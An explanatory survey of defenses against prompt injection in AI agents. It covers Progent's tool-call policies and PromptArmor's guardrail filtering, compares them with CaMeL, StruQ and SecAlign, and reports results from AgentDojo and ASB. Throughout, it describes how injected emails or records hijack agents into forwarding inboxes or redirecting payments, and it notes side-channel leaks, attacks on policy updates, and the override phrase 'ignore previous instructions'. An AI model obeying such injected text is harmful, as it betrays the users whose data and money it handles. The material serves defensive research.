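# Tianneng Shi's Progent and PromptArmor among system-level and model-level defenses against prompt injection

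## Prompt injection and where a defense can act

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where a large language model will read it, and the model follows that text as though the user had written it. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, file storage or payments. A hijacked agent can send messages or move money. In the indirect form of the attack, the attacker puts the instructions in an email, web page or transaction record that the agent opens while working. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say the weakness arises because language models operate on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

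Tianneng Shi of UC Berkeley is first author of two defenses against this attack. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, April 2025) proposes checking each of an agent's actions against explicit rules. The team has since revised the paper substantially, adding new results and a formal check on changes to the rules. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, July 2025) uses an ordinary language model to find the injected text and delete it before the agent reads it. Progent has seven authors and PromptArmor sixteen, including four who worked on both, so the positions in each paper are the team's and not Shi's alone.

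### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Shi and colleagues write the user's request as o₀. At step i, the agent A takes the latest observation and produces an action, cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁). The action is usually a tool call, which is a request to run one named tool with given arguments. The environment E runs the tool and returns a new observation, oᵢ = E(cᵢ). The loop ends when the agent answers instead of calling another tool, or when it reaches a step limit. The agent and environment both keep a memory of earlier steps, so an email the agent read at step 2 can still affect what it does at step 9.

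The Progent paper's running example shows how an attack enters this loop. A user asks an agent to follow a to-do list that Alice emailed. The agent calls a tool to read the email, where she asks for a summary of the recent emails to be posted to Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent then fetches the recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Without a defense, the agent may obey and call its email-sending tool with the stranger's address. If it also posts the summary, the user sees a finished task and no sign of the leak.

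The example is hard because Alice's list is also text that a tool returned, and the agent's whole job is to follow it. A ban on following instructions in tool results would block the task along with the attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call tasks "context-dependent" when the user has authorized the agent to act on what it finds along the way. They reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defenses and concluded that many defenses, and the benchmarks used to test them, largely overlook such tasks.

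### What the attacker can and cannot do

Shi and colleagues assume an honest user, so o₀ is always benign, but the attacker may control any later observation. The attacker cannot retrain the model or edit its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives it. In the email scenario, a stranger can put a message in the inbox but cannot change the user's request. Alice's email is also a later observation that the attacker may control, so a defense cannot assume it is genuine.

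Two kinds of attack fall outside Progent's scope. The first works entirely within the permissions that the task needs, as when a seller's text tricks a shopping agent into preferring the seller's product among several valid options. The second changes only what the agent writes. For example, an injected email could lead the agent to post a false summary to Slack without taking any forbidden action. The PromptArmor paper has a wider scope. One of its examples is a web page whose hidden instructions cause an AI-written search overview to send readers to a malicious site, which involves no harmful tool call. The paper does exclude jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to get around a model's own safety training.

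The first version of Progent's threat model also included an attacker who adds malicious tools to the agent's toolkit. The revised version excludes this attacker, which matters for one of the two benchmarks below.

### Four places to intervene

A defender can step in at four points of the loop, and the email scenario looks different from each.

The earliest a defense can act is during the training of the agent's own model. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune the model to follow the user's instructions even when it reads injected ones. If this training works, the rest of the software doesn't have to change.

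The next place a defense can act is the incoming data. PromptArmor and trained detectors inspect the emails before the agent's model sees them. Methods that need less computation leave the emails as they are and put markers around them, or repeat the user's request after every tool result, in the hope that the model will keep to the user's task.

A defender can also protect the plan. CaMeL takes the order of steps from the user's request alone, so untrusted data cannot redirect the program. This approach fits Alice's to-do list poorly, because the steps in her list arrive by email.

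The last point where a defense can act is the tool call. Progent lets the model read the stranger's instruction and even issue a call to forward the inbox, but blocks the call because no rule permits it. The agent receives an error message and then posts the summary.

Early in the agent's loop, the defender has to recognize an attack in language, which an attacker can rephrase endlessly. At the tool call, the defender only has to judge a tool name and some arguments, but needs to know which calls the particular task requires.

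### Two ways of sorting defenses

The two papers classify defenses differently. In the PromptArmor paper, Shi and colleagues sort them into four groups. Training-based defenses fine-tune the agent's model, and detection-based defenses add a component that finds and blocks injected text. Prompt augmentation covers the delimiters and repeated requests. System-level defenses use methods from traditional computer security, such as isolating programs from one another or limiting their privileges.

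The Progent paper divides defenses into only two levels. System-level defenses use the software around the model to control what an agent can do or which data can influence it. Model-level defenses include fine-tuned models and, less obviously, guardrail models, which are separate models that screen data before the agent's model reads it.

By that second test, PromptArmor is a model-level defense, because whether it removes the stranger's instruction depends on whether a language model recognizes it. The Progent paper classifies defenses by what their protection depends on, and Shi and colleagues argue that their rules give deterministic enforcement and that guardrail models cannot. PromptArmor still counts as model-level even though it sits outside the agent, leaves the agent's model untouched and can run on a different model. In those respects it resembles Progent, which also attaches to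 an existing agent with few changes. PromptArmor does not match the Progent paper's description exactly, because that paper refers to defenders who train their guardrail models, whereas PromptArmor prompts an off-the-shelf one.

Progent also blurs the distinction between system-level and model-level defenses, because it usually relies on a language model's judgment to write its task-specific rules. Ordinary code then does the checking.

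Wang and colleagues offer a third scheme, which classifies defenses by where they intervene. Of the 41 defense papers in their review, 18 work on text going into or out of the model, 7 on the model itself and 16 on the execution of actions. This scheme separates PromptArmor from StruQ and SecAlign and groups it with delimiters.

| Defense | Point in the loop | Shi and colleagues, PromptArmor | Shi and colleagues, Progent | Wang and colleagues |
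|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, SecAlign | Model's training | Training-based | Model-level | Model-level |
| Trained detectors | Incoming data | Detection-based | Model-level | Text-level |
| PromptArmor | Incoming data | Detection-based | Model-level | Text-level |
| Delimiters | Incoming data | Prompt augmentation | No group of their own | Text-level |
| CaMeL | Plan | System-level | System-level | Execution-level |
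| Progent | Tool call | System-level | System-level | Execution-level |

The two-level division is the most useful of the three for judging a security claim, because it separates defenses that can fail when a model misreads a sentence from defenses that fail when someone writes the wrong rule.

### How researchers measure a defense

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Evaluating a defense requires both figures, since an agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but also a utility of zero.

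Researchers measure utility with and without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case toward "utility under attack" only if the agent solves the user's task and the attack has no side effects. An agent that posts the Slack summary but also forwards the inbox gets no credit for that case. A good defense can therefore give an agent higher utility under attack than it would have undefended.

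Defenses that detect injections have two further error rates. The false positive rate is the share of clean data that the detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of contaminated data that it misses. The PromptArmor experiments measure both rates per tool result. A false positive may remove part of a legitimate email, and a false negative leaves the attacker's instruction in the data the agent reads.

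The two papers calculate ASR differently. For PromptArmor, Shi and colleagues report a combined ASR, trying four attacks on each case and counting a success if any of them works. Four attacks that each succeeded on a different tenth of the cases would give a combined ASR of 40 percent but an average of 10 percent. Partly for this reason, the undefended baselines differ. The baseline ASR is 39.9 percent in the revised Progent paper, where the agent runs on GPT-4o, and 54.53 percent in the PromptArmor paper, where it runs on GPT-4.1. Each defense can be compared with its own baseline, but subtracting one paper's result from the other's would not be a fair comparison.

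A low ASR can also mean that a model is incompetent. In tests of 2024 models, Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable ones were easier to attack, because weak models often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), Mixtral-8x7B completed none of the ordinary tasks and had an average ASR of 19 percent, while GPT-4o completed 79 percent and had an ASR of 64 percent. To account for both measures, the paper multiplies utility without an attack by (1 − ASR), which gives Mixtral a score of zero and GPT-4o about 28 percent. This score is useful for ranking models, but it treats a failed task and a successful attack as interchangeable.

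### AgentDojo and ASB

Both of Shi's papers rely on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent reads and changes realistic data. Its tasks are divided into four suites. Debenedetti and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task (an attacker's goal) in the same suite, producing 629 attack cases from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks.

| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
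|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown: *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a figure of over 900 combinations.

User tasks range from counting the day's appointments to jobs that need up to 18 consecutive tool calls. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated inbox or bank account to check whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

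One of the automatic checks, for a Slack task, counts an attack as successful if the attacker's tool call appears in the agent's log, even if a defense blocked the call. Shi and colleagues corrected those results by hand when they tested Progent. They also dropped two of the seven travel injection tasks, in which the attacker steers the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that someone who controls the hotel's listing could change it directly, and that a human reader would be fooled as well. The argument is fair, and the exclusion follows from their threat model, but it removes 40 of the original 629 cases, all of a kind that Progent cannot stop. The PromptArmor experiments use all 629 cases.

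A larger reservation is that AgentDojo's built-in attacks are generic templates, such as a message marked as important which says that the attacker's task must come first. Its creators warn that for any fixed attack, it is easy to build a fragile defense that stops it. They intended researchers to add adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes against a particular defense. Wang and colleagues found that defenders still test mainly against hand-written templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to find wording that works.

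ASB, which Shi and colleagues use as a second test for Progent, covers a wider range of scenarios with simpler tasks. It has 50 ordinary tasks and 400 attack tasks across ten scenarios, including finance, e-commerce and autonomous driving, with one agent per scenario. The injections use five templates. The simplest appends the attacker's instruction to a tool result, while others first add a claim that the original task is complete or a command to ignore earlier instructions.

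ASB also assumes a stronger attacker than Progent does, one who may tamper with the user's prompt, the system prompt and the agent's memory. The Progent tests use only ASB's indirect injections, but even in these the attacker has added tools to the agent's toolkit, and an attack counts as successful when the agent uses them. A rule that allows only the tools the task needs can therefore block the attacker's tools by name. In AgentDojo's banking suite, a defense has to check the recipient of a payment, because the user may want to pay a bill while the attacker wants a transfer to another account, and both need a payment tool.

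## Progent and other defenses that restrict what an agent can do

Progent applies least privilege to an agent's tool calls, meaning that the agent should be able to make only the calls its task requires. Shi and colleagues call an agent's list of rules its policy. They treat the agent as a black box, so the same rule checker works with any model or prompts.

### Rules and checks

Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, and conditions on the tool's arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern. For example, a rule might allow the Slack tool only when the recipient is "alice", or forbid bank transfers above a certain amount. Developers write the rules in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing structured data. Many model providers already use this format to define tools.

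When the agent issues a call, the checker first tests it against the forbid rules for that tool and blocks it if any of them matches. It then tests the call against the allow rules, runs it if one matches, and otherwise blocks it. In the first version of Progent, rules had priority numbers, so a high-priority allow rule could override a forbid rule. In the revised version, forbid rules always override allow rules.

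When a call is blocked, the agent by default receives a message that gives the reason and asks it to finish the user's task some other way. Shi and colleagues tested the first version on an agent that writes code to query medical records. The attack poisoned the agent's stored examples to make it delete the database. A hand-written rule forbidding deletion brought the ASR to zero, and the agent rewrote its code correctly after the block.

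Progent combines two policies. The developer writes a generic policy for all tasks, which covers dangers that are the same in each one. Writing new rules by hand for every request would be tedious, so a language model writes a task policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the first task policy before the agent has read any outside data, so an injected email cannot influence that policy.

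Under the revised algorithm, only the generic policy's forbid rules set an outer limit on the agent's actions, although Shi and colleagues claim a property called "Generic Confinement", whose name suggests that the whole generic policy does. If no generic rule matches a call, the task policy can still allow it. In the AgentDojo tests, the generic policy allows read-only tools, but a task policy can also allow payments. A developer who wants a firm limit has to forbid everything outside it in the generic policy.

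### Changing the rules during a task

The first task policy is often incomplete. When a user asks an agent to follow Alice's to-do list, the request doesn't show that the agent will need Slack. Progent therefore lets a language model revise the task policy in two steps as the agent learns more. The model first sees the user's request, the tools and the latest tool call, but not its result, and decides whether an update might be necessary. If so, it reads the result and writes a new policy. Withholding the result from the first step keeps any attacker's text in it away from the decision to update, but the model is still exposed to that text in the second step.

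The revised version adds a formal check on the policies the model writes. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. Otherwise it is an expansion. Narrowings take effect immediately, and expansions need approval.

Progent compares these sets with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. It cannot compare them call by call because they can be infinite. A policy allows a call when at least one allow rule matches and no forbid rule does. The solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no such call exists, the update is a narrowing.

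Suppose the old policy allows Slack messages to anyone and the new one allows them only to alice. The solver searches for a recipient r such that r = "alice" and the old policy blocks r. The old policy blocks nobody, so the search fails and the update is a narrowing. If the update instead changed the recipient from alice to anyone, the solver would find a recipient such as "bob", and the update would be an expansion. Replacing alice with bob would also be an expansion, even though each policy allows only one recipient.

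In the email scenario, a run could go like this:

| What happens | Change to the task policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to follow Alice's list | Allow reading Alice's email | Starting policy |
| The agent reads the list | Allow reading recent emails and sending Slack messages | Expansion, which the user approves |
| The agent finds Alice's Slack username | Fix the Slack recipient to alice | Narrowing, which takes effect immediately |
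| The agent reads the stranger's email, which fools the updating model | Allow sending email to the stranger | Expansion, which the user rejects |
| The agent tries to forward the inbox anyway | None | The checker blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary |

### What monotonic confinement guarantees

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed tool calls cannot grow without approval. It follows from applying the subset test repeatedly, because if A(P₂) ⊆ A(P₁) and A(P₁) ⊆ A(P₀), then A(P₂) ⊆ A(P₀). However many updates an attacker triggers, the agent stays within the starting policy or the last expansion someone approved.

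The guarantee assumes that every tool call passes through the checker, that the starting policy is sound, and that whoever approves expansions does so wisely. The second assumption is the most likely to fail unnoticed. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple without giving an account number. The first policy has to allow transfers to any account, and an update restricts them to Apple's account once a trusted lookup tool returns the number. If the number came from an untrusted source instead, an attacker could get the updating model to restrict transfers to the attacker's own account. The solver would accept this update as a narrowing because the old policy already allowed that account.

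The check partly answers a criticism from Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They argue that malicious text in a tool result could lead the updating model to loosen the policy, because Progent's only protection at that step is careful prompting. They recommend that a separate model evaluate updates in isolation from the agent. Their description matches the earlier version of Progent, which had no solver check. In the revised version, no wording in an email can make the solver classify an expansion as a narrowing, but someone still has to judge whether an expansion is legitimate.

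How much a user approves at once also matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant to analyze small formal models of agents. In one model, once the user approves a reply, the monitor permits one use of the sending tool with any content. An injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data before the real reply goes out. Approving the exact message prevents this leak, unless the attacker can also observe the timing of the agent's steps. The proof doesn't apply to Progent, whose agents don't follow a plan fixed in advance as Dongol's do. For Progent's users, though, approving only Slack messages to alice still seems much safer than approving every use of the Slack tool.

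### Results

Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with GPT-4o as both the agent's model and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, most of the protection came from the starting policy:

| Configuration | ASR on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| Starting policy only | 2.5% |
| With updates, all expansions approved automatically | 1.0% |
| With updates, simulated careful user | 0% |

On ASB, ASR fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

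The figures of 1.0 and 3.9 percent come from runs that approved every expansion automatically. They show that GPT-4o usually writes good policies, but they don't test monotonic confinement, which has no effect when approval is automatic. The 0 percent figure does involve user approval, but Shi and colleagues assumed a user with strong security awareness, who would never allow transfers to arbitrary recipients and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. With such a user, a figure close to zero is unsurprising. The finding that only 6 percent of updates needed approval is more informative, because it suggests that users would not face constant requests.

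The AgentDojo figures also leave out the 40 hotel cases. If all of those attacks had succeeded, the attack success rate with automatic approval would have been about 7 percent over the original 629 cases.

Results from the first version show why Progent allows expansions. With GPT-4o, updates raised no-attack utility from 61.9 to 90.5 percent in the Slack suite, where the agent often discovers what it needs as it works. In banking, updates lowered ASR from 9.7 to 2.8 percent by tightening rules that were initially too broad. With four other models, including o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, updates barely improved utility and substantially raised ASR. Shi and colleagues suggest that these models were worse at separating useful information from injected instructions.

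They also tested attacks aimed at the updating model. In the first version of the paper, adding a sentence that told the model to permit the necessary tools raised the banking ASR from 2.8 to 12.5 percent, although the overall ASR never rose above 4.0 percent. In the revised paper, they repeated the test with automatic approval and three attacks, one generated by AgentVigil, an automated search tool, and again found only small increases.

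### A replication with a small model

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues independently tested Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both agent and policy writer. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites against all the injection tasks in the same suite, and repeated the study three times. They used Progent's default settings, which permit expansions.

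Average ASR fell from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, but utility under attack also fell, from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The tradeoff is clearest in the Slack suite, where ASR fell from 58.3 to 10.8 percent and utility from 47.5 to 20.8 percent. The workspace suite did not contribute to the drop in ASR because no attack succeeded there even without the defense.

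Narisetty and colleagues also wrote an attack that disguised the malicious action as a routine, authorized step, hoping the model that updates Progent's policies would permit it. The attack success rate (ASR) was 2.6 percent, lower than with the ordinary attack. They suspect that the softer wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the result is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The fall in ASR under the ordinary attack still supports Shi and colleagues' main finding. The loss of utility is a reason not to use a weak model to write policies.

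### The limits that Progent's authors name

Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs or attacks that do harm only through text. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that users may approve expansions of an agent's permissions that they should have rejected.

Progent's rules are also less suited to graphical interfaces. They work well when the effect is clear from the tool call itself, such as sending money to a particular account. An agent that clicks on a screen may supply only a position, and the effect depends on what is displayed there. Shi and colleagues suggest future policies that confine clicks to certain applications or regions of the screen, perhaps with a vision model writing the rules.

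### Separating the planner from the data

Other system-level defenses change the agent's structure so that untrusted text never reaches the part that chooses actions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, proposed an early design in 2023 called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted data. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by labels such as "email summary 1" and never receives their content.

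This protects the sequence of actions but not the data that the actions use. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has planted instructions there, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document to that address even though it never processed the injected text.

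IsolateGPT separates applications instead of models. It runs each application in its own environment and requires the user to approve risky steps, such as communication between applications or actions that cannot be undone. In the email scenario, the user would have to approve moving a summary from the email application to Slack.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, keeps the two models and also tracks where each piece of data came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. In Willison's example, a user wants to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the address, and passes it to the email-sending tool.

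A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record its source and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, which might allow email to trusted recipients and require the user's approval for others. An injection that reaches the quarantined model can therefore change a variable's value, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), but cannot give the planner new instructions.

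Within CaMeL's threat model, this is a stronger guarantee than Progent's because it doesn't depend on a model writing good permissions for each task, though it does depend on people writing good policies for the tools. Willison worries about that burden, and about users who tire of approval requests and start accepting everything. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's creators report that it completes 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent without a defense, and uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. These results are from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model.

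CaMeL can also leak information indirectly, through side channels. Its creators demonstrated two, one of which uses errors that an attacker triggers. Dongol proved that a similar leak exists in a simplified model of CaMeL's normal mode. The program asks the quarantined model a question and then sends the attacker either 1 or 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers are harmless constants, so they pass the tag check, but an injected answer can make the choice depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL's strict mode should close this channel because it also tags values with the conditions that led to them. *SoK* (2026) warns that data flows the policy permits individually may still be harmful in combination.

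A more practical problem is that the program has to be written before the agent reads anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that dual-model designs have no solution for tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data. Alice's to-do list is such a task. Progent can handle it, but only by letting the agent's model read the list and asking someone to approve the new permissions.

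FIDES, from Microsoft, also tracks data, labeling each item by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. It checks the labels against fixed policies before each tool call, and the agent can keep untrusted tool results in variables that its planner doesn't read. FIDES allows a sensitive call only if the decision to make it is based on trusted input. It would block an agent from posting to Slack because of an instruction in Alice's email, unless the policy counted that email as trusted. Villa and colleagues note that an agent whose plan breaks the policy has to find another plan or halt, and that nobody knows how often it halts.

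### Adding rules or redesigning the agent

Shi and colleagues object to these redesigns mainly on practical grounds. CaMeL and IsolateGPT require substantial changes to an agent's architecture, while Progent wraps the tools of an existing agent. Progent can also run as a proxy between the agent and its tools, which lets users protect products whose code they cannot change.

In exchange for that convenience, Progent doesn't track where an argument came from. Suppose a rule allows Slack messages to alice. The checker can confirm the recipient, but not whether the message summarizes ordinary emails or contains a password reset code from one of them. CaMeL's tags stay attached to the data, so its policy can block the message if alice may not read the source. Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding such tracking to a tool-call monitor like Progent, but warn that the monitor cannot observe how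 the agent's model combined trusted and untrusted text to produce an argument.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each model ran the agent and wrote its own Progent policies or CaMeL programs.

| Defense | ASR | Utility without an attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
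| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |

Progent's policies let at least one attack through on 14 of the 15 models and also blocked calls that legitimate tasks needed. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but 8 of the 15 models failed to write a working program in more than 15 percent of runs. Xu and colleagues chose small models to make the case for their own defense, which doesn't use security rules written by a model, so their figures are weak evidence of how either system would perform with a leading model.

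They also tried an attack that planted a false record matching the user's description of the item they wanted. On eight of the models, it succeeded in 49 of 104 cases without a defense, 32 with Progent and 2 with CaMeL. A rule about tool names and argument values offers little help when the false record looks just like the real one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects CaMeL's disadvantage in utility to shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. Xu and colleagues found some support for this within the Gemma-4 family, where the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9 percent for the smallest model to 3.3 percent for the largest they tested. But they found no significant trend across all 15 models. Within the Qwen3 family, however, the attack success rate against Progent rose from 3.0 to 14.2 percent as the models grew, because larger models were more likely to follow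 injections and did not write policies tight enough to compensate.

Shi and colleagues propose combining Progent with CaMeL by writing CaMeL's security policies in Progent's language. Developers would then have a standard format for the rules, and CaMeL's interpreter would track the data.

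## PromptArmor, trained models and detectors

Progent and CaMeL limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. PromptArmor, StruQ, SecAlign and trained detectors try to prevent the hijacking, and they depend on a model's ability to tell instructions the agent should follow from those it shouldn't.

### How PromptArmor cleans the data

PromptArmor sits between an agent's tools and its model. Each time a tool returns data, it goes through these steps:

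1. It asks a guardrail model whether the data contains a prompt injection.
2. If the guardrail answers no, the data goes to the agent unchanged.
3. If the guardrail answers yes, it also quotes the injected text.
4. Ordinary code finds the quoted text in the data and deletes it.
5. The agent receives the rest of the data and continues with the user's task.

The guardrail can be any general-purpose model, including the one the agent runs on. Models often change spaces or punctuation when they quote, so PromptArmor finds the text to delete by searching for the quoted words in order and allowing any characters between them. This fuzzy match still works if the line breaks differ, but it fails if the guardrail paraphrases, and the injection then stays in the data.

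In the email scenario, the guardrail first checks Alice's to-do list, which looks like an injection. Shi and colleagues say the guardrail can compare suspicious text with the user's task, but here the task is to do whatever the list says. If the guardrail wrongly flags the list, PromptArmor deletes it and the agent has nothing to carry out.

In the recent emails, which come next, the guardrail should quote the stranger's request to forward the inbox, and PromptArmor should then delete that request. The agent summarizes the remaining text and posts the summary to Slack without asking for the user's approval. But if the guardrail misses the request, PromptArmor has no second check.

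### The case for an off-the-shelf model

Shi and colleagues give four arguments for this design:

- **Easy deployment:** PromptArmor adds a step in front of an existing agent without changing the agent, and it runs without human help.
- **Generalization:** Large models already recognize many kinds of malicious instruction, so developers don't have to collect training examples for each new task. They can adjust the guardrail by rewording its prompt.
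- **Low cost:** There is no special model to design or train.
- **Improvement over time:** The defense gets better whenever AI companies release better general-purpose models, while specialized detectors attract less investment and may fall behind.

The cost argument holds better for development than for operation, since every tool result requires another model call. Smaller models would make those calls cheaper, but they can also be much worse guardrails. The argument that the defense improves with better models is more persuasive, although attackers can use better models too.

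### Results with 2025 models

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 agents. The guardrail models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Defense | False positives | False negatives | Utility under attack | Combined ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.27% | 54.53% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.35% | 6.84% |
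| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.68% | 0.47% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.02% | 0.00% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.35% | 0.08% |
| Repeating the user's request | – | – | 76.39% | 29.89% |
| Delimiters | – | – | 67.52% | 51.51% |

The 0.08 percent figure for o4-mini is puzzling, because a single success in 629 cases would already be 0.16 percent, but the overall pattern is clear. More than half of the attacks succeeded when GPT-4.1 was running the agent, but it missed almost none when it was used only to detect them. Earlier researchers had concluded that prompting an ordinary model to detect injections did not work.

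Shi and colleagues blame those earlier failures on weaker models and poorly designed prompts. Their own experiments point mostly to the models. GPT-3.5 could not explain what "prompt injection" meant, and without a definition it missed 60.24 percent of contaminated results, leaving an ASR of 34.50 percent. Adding a definition written by GPT-4.1 cut the ASR to 6.84 percent, but false positives rose from 0.06 to 11.24 percent and utility under attack fell below that of the undefended agent. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worked equally well with different prompts.

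Model size also mattered within the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 62.57 percent of clean results. When allowed to reason before answering, it instead missed 75.71 percent of contaminated results. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.59 percent of contaminated results without reasoning and 15.78 percent with it. The 32-billion-parameter model had close to zero errors of both kinds, with or without reasoning.

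Shi and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1 had memorized AgentDojo. They gave it the beginning of each sample and compared its continuation with the original text. Only 3.5 percent of the continuations passed the similarity threshold of 0.6, and the average similarity was 0.34, so rote memorization probably doesn't explain the results. GPT-4.1 could still have learned the general style of these attacks, since phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" had circulated for years.

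### Low error rates are not a guarantee

For a harder test, Shi and colleagues used *AgentVigil* (2025), the search tool from the Progent tests. Shi and four other PromptArmor authors helped create the tool. In AgentVigil's own tests on new tasks, its attacks succeeded 65 percent of the time against agents running on o3-mini and 59 percent against those running on GPT-4o.

| Target used to tune the attacks | ASR without a defense | ASR with PromptArmor | False negatives |
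|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agents | 70.48% | 0.00% | 4.86% |
| Agents with PromptArmor | 36.99% | 0.34% | 2.26% |

The attack success rate (ASR) of 0.34 percent is impressive, but the adaptive attack used to measure it was fairly weak. This attack succeeded much less often against undefended agents than the other attack did, and the guardrail missed fewer of its injections. The tool apparently did not learn to evade the guardrail, so the test provides little evidence of how well the guardrail would stop an attacker who does.

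Even without a better attacker, small error rates add up. If each error were independent, the chance of at least one error in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate. With GPT-4.1's false negative rate of 0.13 percent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 injections gets past the guardrail is:

1 − 0.9987¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 73 percent

The same formula applies to false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.56 percent, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 clean results is:

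1 − 0.9944¹⁰⁰ ≈ 43 percent

An agent could read that many results in six of AgentDojo's longest tasks. At the higher miss rate of 4.86 percent, an attacker would need only 14 injections for an even chance of getting at least one through.

In practice, a guardrail's errors are not independent, because it tends to give the same answer to the same text. Sending one failed injection 1,000 times therefore gains an attacker little, but an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on other people. An injection that the guardrail misses may still fail, because the agent's own model may ignore it. In the first AgentVigil test, the guardrail missed nearly 5 percent of contaminated results, yet no attack achieved its goal.

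### Training a model to ignore injections

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) takes its main idea from the defense against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data and the database runs it. Programmers solved this problem by sending commands and data separately, and *StruQ* proposes the same separation for language models.

A front end puts the user's instructions and the outside data in separate sections with reserved markers between them, and removes any such markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge a new section. The researchers then fine-tune a model on ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data section, which the target answer ignores.

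StruQ reduced the success rate of every tested hand-written attack to below 2 percent. But an automated attack that uses the model's gradients still succeeded 58 percent of the time on a Llama model, down from 97 percent.

SecAlign keeps the separate sections but also teaches the model which answers to avoid. Suppose the user asks for a recipe and the data names a dish, followed by a question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer, y⁺, is a recipe, and the rejected answer, y⁻, is about yoga. For an input x, training minimizes this loss:

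L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the answer about yoga less likely, relative to the original model. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its original behavior.

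Sizhe Chen, first author of both papers, reports that strong automated attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ. But *SecAlign* (2024) does not present the method as a complete solution, and mentions agents only as a possible future use.

### Why SecAlign failed on agents

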